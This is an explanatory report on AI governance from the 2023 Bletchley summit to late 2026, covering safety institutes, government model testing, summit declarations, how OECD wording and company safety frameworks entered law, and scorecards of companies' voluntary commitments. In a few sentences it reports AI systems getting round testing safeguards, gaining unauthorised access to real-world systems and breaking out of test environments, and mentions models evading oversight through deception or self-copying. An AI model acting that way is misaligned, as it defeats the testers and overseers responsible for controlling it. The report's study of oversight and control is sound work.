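An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain had built most of its institute before the summit. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. In September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and began hiring researchers from universities and AI companies. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, and ministers launched it at Bletchley on 2 November. The institute took over the taskforce's chair, staff and work.

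Britain would almost certainly have had a team testing models even without the summit. The summit probably made the team permanent sooner and gave it an international role, because a host government wants an achievement to present to attendees.

The American institute has a similar history. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing AI and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, on the first day of the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in London. The G7's Hiroshima announcement had also come out days before the summit, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings companies and campaigners together, called this a "week of action". The Commerce Department would have needed an office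 for the new work anyway. Bletchley may have determined the office's name and the date of the announcement, but there is little reason to think it had any further effect.

The evidence for an effect is stronger in countries that had no earlier plans for a safety institute. Japan announced one in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and opened it in February 2024. Canada set aside money for one in April 2024, and Singapore and South Korea followed. These governments also copied the British name, which suggests they got the idea from Britain. The campaign group ControlAI credits the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, with an international commitment to build safety institutes, but Japan and Canada had already acted by then. The Seoul summit better explains the institute in South Korea, which hosted it. Australia joined the Seoul commitment but didn't announce its own institute until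 November 2025, eighteen months later.

The signatories at Bletchley put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their agenda, a goal that a government could meet by hiring two people. Japan and the others did more than the Declaration required, apparently because Britain and the United States had shown them what to build. This may be the largest change that followed from the meeting, but a researcher who only checked compliance with the Declaration would miss it.

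### The network and its new name

The governments at Bletchley resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to co-operate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members and the United States as chair.

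Governments had announced no such network before November 2023, and most of the institutes it connects did not exist. The network also has a clear source in the Declaration's text, so of everything governments built after Bletchley, it is among the most likely to have resulted from the summits. But it is less inclusive than the Declaration suggested. China signed the Declaration but was not a member of the network.

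Members have used the network for joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first trial showed that small differences in method could change a model's score considerably. The tests are useful because one institute's findings are of little use to another if the two measure differently. But no company or government has to act on the results.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would focus on crime and national security and not on questions such as bias. The network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration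 disliked talk of AI safety but accepted measurement. The narrower name may also reflect narrower work, with less attention now given to problems that have no obvious security angle.

### A shared scientific report

The UK, which hosted the summit, also proposed a report on what scientists know about advanced AI, modelled loosely on the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Countries at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair the work. His team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations (UN). A second edition followed in February 2026, after two shorter updates.

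The International AI Safety Report is the other strong candidate for an effect of the declaration. Sunak had proposed the expert panel only a week before the summit, and the governments that attended nominated panel members, which made the report international. Individual scientists could have written something similar, but they could not have given it the backing of both China and the United States. The first edition had that backing, but the United States did not back the second.

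The UN has since created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In November 2026 the panel published a brief on why countries should test AI systems in their own languages, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). So a global scientific assessment of AI would probably exist by now even without the Bletchley summit. The summit brought one forward by about two years and focused it more on severe risks, but did not oblige governments to act on the findings.

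### Testing before release

At Bletchley, Sunak announced that leading AI companies and a group of governments, which did not include China, had agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was only partly new. In June 2023 he had said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. In July seven companies had promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems before release.

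Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet let the British institute test models before release. In August 2024 the American institute announced formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published their findings.

It is hard to tell from such reports whether a test changed anything, because a company that fixes a problem has no duty to mention it. In September 2025, however, OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. This is a change in a company's conduct, prompted by a body that the US government announced on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The link to Bletchley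 is indirect, though. The executive order would probably have produced a similar body anyway, and other security researchers might have found the same flaws.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

The institutions grew while the focus of the summit texts changed. The table shows how many parties endorsed each text and whether the two leading AI powers were among them.

| Text | Parties | United States | China |
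|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | No | No |
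| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November | No | No |

The Seoul summit produced the most specific language of the first four. Ministers said severe risks could come from models that can help people without state backing make chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight, for instance through deception or self-copying. They also aimed to draft proposals before the next summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments at Seoul.

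The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and broadened it to cover jobs, energy use, culture and open access to technology. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but they did not continue the work from Seoul. The deadline that the ministers had set themselves, which would have required governments to agree on what was too dangerous, had passed without a joint result.

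Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris summit statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Counting both countries as opponents of AI safety would be a mistake, because Britain's official position was that the text was too weak on part of the subject.

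The New Delhi declaration had more signatories than any earlier summit declaration, and the United States was again among them. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and pointed to voluntary initiatives for achieving it. The head of the American delegation told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration that week, which is good evidence that it committed its signatories to very little.

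### What the change of American administration undid

The American institute, the safety-reporting requirement and US support for the summits all depended on the president, because Congress had not passed a law to establish any of them. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers to report their safety tests. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

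CAISI survived, however, and continued its testing. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that these allow the government to examine models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with some safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions help testers find out what a model can do if somebody gets past its safeguards.

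The administration then moved further back towards the policy it had abandoned. In June 2026 it used a new executive order to ask companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

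Officials completed a framework for the tests in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A secret framework may still help the government and the companies, which know what it contains. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it, so concern for its reputation gives the company little reason to comply.

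On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a non-binding accord with AI companies. Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One deadline gives the companies until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. None of the international declarations sets such a near deadline for such a specific task.

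CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Sources told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the request raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A president who can close or rename an institute can also put pressure on it, which may make companies and foreign governments trust its findings less.

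The change of administration ended the legal duty to report, removed American support from the Paris statement and the second scientific report, and changed the institute's name twice. Government testing continued, and now covers more companies than it did under Biden. The Bletchley Declaration probably isn't the reason, because the June order concentrates on models that are good at hacking, which would have worried the administration whatever its predecessor had signed. But in 2026 the administration could use the institute's existing staff, agreements and experience instead of starting from nothing.

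### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first of three new texts. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, said that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders who signed it were responding to these events, whereas governments at Bletchley had described dangers that might arise.

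They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain scientific expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

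The last idea goes well beyond Bletchley and brings back the thresholds that governments had dropped after Seoul. But to "explore" an institution is a small commitment. The first request is also odd, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. The presidents and prime ministers who signed could propose such laws in their own countries, but they did not promise to.

The first list of 20 countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed leaders' calls at the UN that week but wanted practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

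France gathered a smaller group on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more precise than the Bletchley Declaration on several subjects.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of a model | Governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce them | Developers commit to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate", to support independent evaluation |
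| Shutting a model down | Nothing | Developers commit to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Test results | No promise to publish | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| Serious incidents | Nothing | Signatories commit to share information and recognise the value of aligned reporting, and of exploring whether a further mechanism would help |
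| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments commit to offer secure, confidential channels without retaliation |
| Next step | A meeting in 2024 | No date |

Breaches of two of these promises would be fairly easy to detect. Anyone can look for a public repository, and an employee of an AI company can find out whether a government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The shutdown promise is just as definite but harder to check from outside, especially for models that a company uses only internally.

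The promise on independent evaluation is much looser. It applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep it by carrying on as before. All signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds no obligation in a country whose authorities have done neither.

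The list of signatories to the Paris declaration changed within a day. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The number of companies fell from ten to nine because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The drafters had also added "verification" to the matters that the signatories considered urgent. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reports.

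Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed Macron's Paris Call, but the US government did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. It also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call has no means of enforcement, and notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Macron argued in his message of 23 November that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles. This is still only a proposal, but it would make the commitment more binding and give Google and Meta a commercial reason to sign.

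The third text came from a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. In its call to action, the summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. These requests are sensible if countries are to test models themselves, but the call is addressed to nearly everyone, so no particular government would obviously be in breach if the money did not arrive.

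António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and asked UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, and to finish it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to that timetable. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026). This shows one declaration being used to support the next, but not yet a change in policy.

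### Lasting institutions or repeated promises

On a favourable reading, the summits produced institutions that remained after the politicians who founded them left office. Bletchley gave other countries a model for a safety institute, Seoul led to a network, and the expert report reached a second edition. When models began to break out of test environments, governments had people who could examine them and compare findings with colleagues abroad. The Paris signatories of 2026 could build on the network and the company commitments from Seoul. The declarations have also become more specific, which sceptics of soft law would not expect.

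On an unfavourable reading, governments keep asking for the same things. Leaders called for testing, openness and cooperation in 2023 and were still doing so in 2026, when companies had built far more capable models. The promises became more precise mainly after the parties who would find them most burdensome had left. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only ten were on the first list for the September call, and five were among the nine governments in Paris. The United States and China joined the undemanding New Delhi Declaration but stayed out of the more demanding texts that autumn, a pattern Downs and colleagues would predict.

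There is good evidence for the favourable reading on institutions and for the unfavourable one on the texts themselves. Nearly all the institutions date from the first year or so after Bletchley, when the American government still supported the project. No government has yet accepted a limit on AI development as a result of signing one of the texts. It is too early to judge the Paris Declaration, which was less than a month old at the start of December 2026.

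Tracing events cannot show whether the summits made governments slower to legislate, because bills that were never drafted leave no record. In 2026, the American administration decided it wanted to see new models before the public did. Tracing events also cannot show what it would have done if it had not inherited an institute.

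## How the OECD Principles and voluntary codes entered law

Legislators in several countries have borrowed wording from the OECD's AI Principles, mostly from a single sentence that defines an "AI system".

### The OECD definition

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it changed this to a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The new version covers generative AI more clearly and allows for systems whose objectives nobody has spelled out.

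*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces both versions into later laws and policies. The borrowing is easy to see in five texts.

| Legal text | Words shared with the OECD | OECD version |
|---|---|---|
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, January 2021 | "human-defined objectives", "real or virtual environments" | 2019 |
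| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | "explicit or implicit objective", "physical or virtual environments" | 2023 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "varying levels of autonomy", "explicit or implicit objectives" | Both |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | 2023 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, September 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives", "physical or virtual environments" | 2023 |

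These matches are too close to be coincidence. The negotiators of the Council of Europe convention changed little more than "can" to "may". The US Congress also copied a second passage from the OECD's expert group, about systems that perceive their environment and turn those perceptions into models.

The definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained the OECD's 2019 phrase about human-defined objectives. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, and EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act a month later. The Council of the EU announced that the deal "aligns the definition with the approach proposed" by the OECD, which lists this statement among official references to its work. However, the European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023, written before the OECD's revision, already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical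 or virtual environments". Some of the wording may therefore have passed from the EU to the OECD, or both may have taken it from the same discussions.

Lists of adopters can make the OECD definition look more widespread than it is. Adams and colleagues list Canada's directive on automated decision-making, but the definition they quote from it, about technology that assists or replaces human judgement, has almost nothing in common with the OECD's. American federal law also contains a competing definition, from a 2018 defence act. Congress later adopted the OECD wording, but it referred to the 2018 definition again in 2022, as did the White House budget office in 2025.

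### Why shared wording is not shared conduct

A law's definition of AI determines which systems it covers, while other clauses set the duties. Congress used the OECD's wording in an act that coordinates federal work on AI but places no safety duties on companies. Colorado's legislators used it in a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and housing, then postponed the law's implementation.

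President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report safety tests, took its definition of AI from the 2021 act. President Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's policy took its definition from the same act, although his administration had just stopped requiring those reports. A researcher who tracked only the definition would miss that change.

Readers also interpret similar wording differently. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2023 definition, argues that systems following hand-written rules cannot be said to "infer" anything and so fall outside it. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado, thinks the state's nearly identical wording covers rule-based systems. In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines to explain the EU's legal definition, which had itself borrowed from soft law. The law firm White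 & Case still finds that the definition leaves room for substantial doubt.

A common definition still helps companies that sell in several countries, because they can check once whether a product counts as AI. But Mitchell knows of nobody in industry who uses the 2023 definition, and the record contains no evidence that any company changed a product because of it.

The OECD's own reviews do not fill this gap. Its five-year report relied heavily on counts of strategies and self-reported policies. An earlier stocktake, from 2023, gives examples of policies under each principle, which show what governments tried but not whether the Principles led them to try it or whether it worked.

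Other writers make these counts sound more impressive when they repeat them. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, writes that the OECD lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives "aligned with the OECD AI Principles". But the OECD's database can include a policy that nobody has checked against the Principles. Golpayegani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that texts such as the OECD's had limited practical effect because they were non-binding, but their evidence is no stronger. They studied the themes of 13 documents and did not examine how readers of those documents behaved.

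### How safety frameworks became legal duties

A second route into law began with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish such frameworks. The EU and California have since made parts of this practice compulsory.

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

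The articles that impose these duties are short. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes in much more detail how to fulfil them. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

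Signing the code is voluntary, and in 2025 Meta refused to sign while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. Signing does not guarantee compliance either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose AI models. The Commission had the power to make a code valid for every company, which would have turned it fully into hard law, but the EU removed that power in its 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

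Since January 2026, a California act has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer largely decides what to promise, and the state can penalise it for breaking those promises. In the act's findings, legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was neither consistent nor sufficient. They therefore treated the voluntary practice as a reason to legislate, although critics of soft law expect such practice to delay legislation.

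| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models, report serious incidents | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
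| Enforcement | The Commission, through its AI Office; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state attorney general; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Still voluntary | Signing the Code | The level of risk a company accepts, and whether outsiders test its models |

A weakness of the Californian approach is that companies can limit their exposure to penalties by promising less. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still matters for companies that had already published frameworks. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. Now it could also have to pay a penalty, and it would have to explain publicly any decision to weaken its commitments. The law requires more of developers that had never written a framework.

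It is harder to say how much the international declarations contributed to this. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so the practice began inside the industry. The Seoul commitments spread it to more companies and probably made it look normal to legislators. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations came instead from Biden's executive order, which was binding, and the figure survived in state law after Trump had revoked the order.

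The effect of the European rules outside Europe is also disputed, and the mapping study sets out both sides. One side holds that a developer can train a single model, give European customers the full documentation, and give everyone else the minimum. The other replies that the Code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and that making a less safe version for other markets would not be worth the expense. Both could be right about different duties. A company can easily limit a risk report to Europe, but it would have less reason to remove a safeguard from a model it has already trained.

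### How much law twenty jurisdictions have made

Europe and California are unusual. The mapping study, published as a working paper in August 2026, covered twenty jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. Its five researchers searched the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

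The researchers normally recorded each relevant section of a document as one provision. They coded the document's legal force separately from the force of its wording, so that they would not count a "must" in a guidance note as law. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a predefined search. AI tools did much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

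The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. The gap was widest in evaluation, where sixteen jurisdictions had 136 provisions between them but only six were binding. Only two of the six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule in force requiring model developers to report serious incidents.

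Definitions followed the same pattern. Only five of the 20 binding documents defined general-purpose AI or something like it, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. The EU and South Korea both wrote a definition with a numerical threshold into law, but a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

These figures suggest that the vocabulary of AI governance has spread much further than the duties. They are less useful for ranking countries, because a long document with many weak sections scores higher than a short law with one strong section. The study also excludes the United States, China, military AI and voluntary industry commitments. Its authors acknowledge that they recorded what the documents require, not whether anyone complies.

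### Guidance that companies treat as an order

None of the 25 Japanese provisions in the study was in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert's example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The government issued it as guidance and did not name the supplier it had in mind, but everybody knew which one it was.

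Governments can harden soft law through procurement, without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI gives ministries check sheets that require suppliers to have their systems tested. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. A supplier that refuses has broken no law, but it may lose the contract. These requirements only affect companies that want to sell to the government.

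The researchers found similar cases elsewhere. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI to the institutions it licenses, and a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but according to one expert, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one of the few cases in this literature where a non-binding text appears to have changed what companies do. An expert in Canada said the country's voluntary code for generative AI had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

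In Japan and the Emirates, the body that issued the guidance already controlled something companies needed, such as a contract or a licence. The OECD and the governments that met at Bletchley had nothing comparable to withhold from AI developers. The evidence is thin, however, because the Japanese and Chilean accounts rest on a few anonymous interviews, and nobody has measured how many Japanese suppliers changed their testing because of the guideline.

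### Whether soft law prepares hard law or delays it

Pasqua calls soft law a "living laboratory" in which governments can try out rules before making them binding. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose transparency and accountability requirements he traces to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The sequence fits his argument, but Europe was already heading towards a law. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, three months after the guidelines came out and before she became Commission president. The guidelines gave the drafters material, but they may have had little to do with the decision to legislate.

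Canada provides some evidence for the opposite view, that soft law gets in the way of legislation. In September 2023 the government launched its voluntary code as a stopgap while Parliament considered an AI bill. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recounts, but the code remained in place. The code did not cause the bill to fail, since the session ended because of a political crisis unrelated to AI. The Canadian expert in the mapping study attributed the government's later reluctance to legislate to its wish to commercialise AI, though the code may also have made it easier to do without a law.

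Australia is a stronger case. In 2024 the government published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails" and proposed making similar ones mandatory for high-risk uses of AI. In October 2025 it issued new voluntary guidance, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices, and in December it dropped the plan for mandatory guardrails and said it would rely on existing laws. The voluntary guidance seems to have substituted for binding rules, although a government that no longer wanted to regulate might have dropped the plan anyway.

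According to the mapping study, Chile and Nigeria each have a single relevant document, a comprehensive AI bill, and no voluntary code that could take its place. Neither bill has passed, which does not fit the idea that voluntary rules are the main obstacle to legislation, because countries without them should then legislate faster. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and experts there blame opposition from universities, businesses and campaign groups, followed by a change of government in March 2026.

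These cases suggest that soft law matters less than what a government already wants to do. A government that intends to legislate can use voluntary texts as a first draft, as the EU did, while an undecided one can cite them when it backs away from legislating, as Australia could. There are too few cases to estimate how often either happens.

### The treaty as a comparison

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a more realistic comparison for soft law than the ideal treaty critics sometimes use, which every country ratifies and obeys. The organisation's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries spent two years drafting the convention, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024.

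By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

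According to LexBlog, the treaty will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Nearly two and a half years after its adoption, the treaty was not yet binding on anyone, whereas the OECD Recommendation applied to its first adherents from the day ministers adopted it in 2019.

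The EU's ratification also shows that selection affects treaties as well as declarations. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. The first party to accept the treaty's duties therefore already had a law to meet them, and ratifying probably required little new from European companies. Norway, which had also promised to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, had not ratified it. Even full ratification would have little effect on frontier models because, according to the mapping study, the convention contains no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose AI.

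## Scorecards of company conduct against promises

AI companies have made more specific promises than most governments, so their compliance is easier to check. Researchers and campaign groups have focused on the pledges companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

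- attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests
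- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- support AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer

Some of these promises covered fewer models than they appear to. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so it covered no models from a company that never caught up with GPT-4. The September text instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

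The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. According to the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

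That last promise could be very expensive to keep. But the companies also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", so a company can rewrite its framework without breaking the Seoul commitments as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons for them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check on the White House pledges. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

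The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

Companies did best on promises to do what they would do anyway to sell a product. All sixteen reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

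Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, but the exact figure depends on the score for Palantir, a data software company. The paper's summary lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero and gives an average of 17 percent. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent.

A zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights and still score zero because it kept the programme confidential. It might have good reason to do so, since a detailed description could help a thief. The researchers still thought it fair to ask for public evidence, because the companies had made their promises in public and often spoke in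 favour of transparency. That is reasonable for a study of accountability, but the scores are a poor guide to how well any company protects its models.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar tools, and the researchers gave full marks on those four to companies that made no audio or image models. Those marks alone gave such a company 13 percent, equal to Apple's entire score. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

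### How many companies published a safety framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it included frameworks from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as meeting the commitment.

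*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the count was still twelve in September 2026, nineteen months after the deadline. Compliance with the simplest part of the Seoul commitments was therefore 60 percent.

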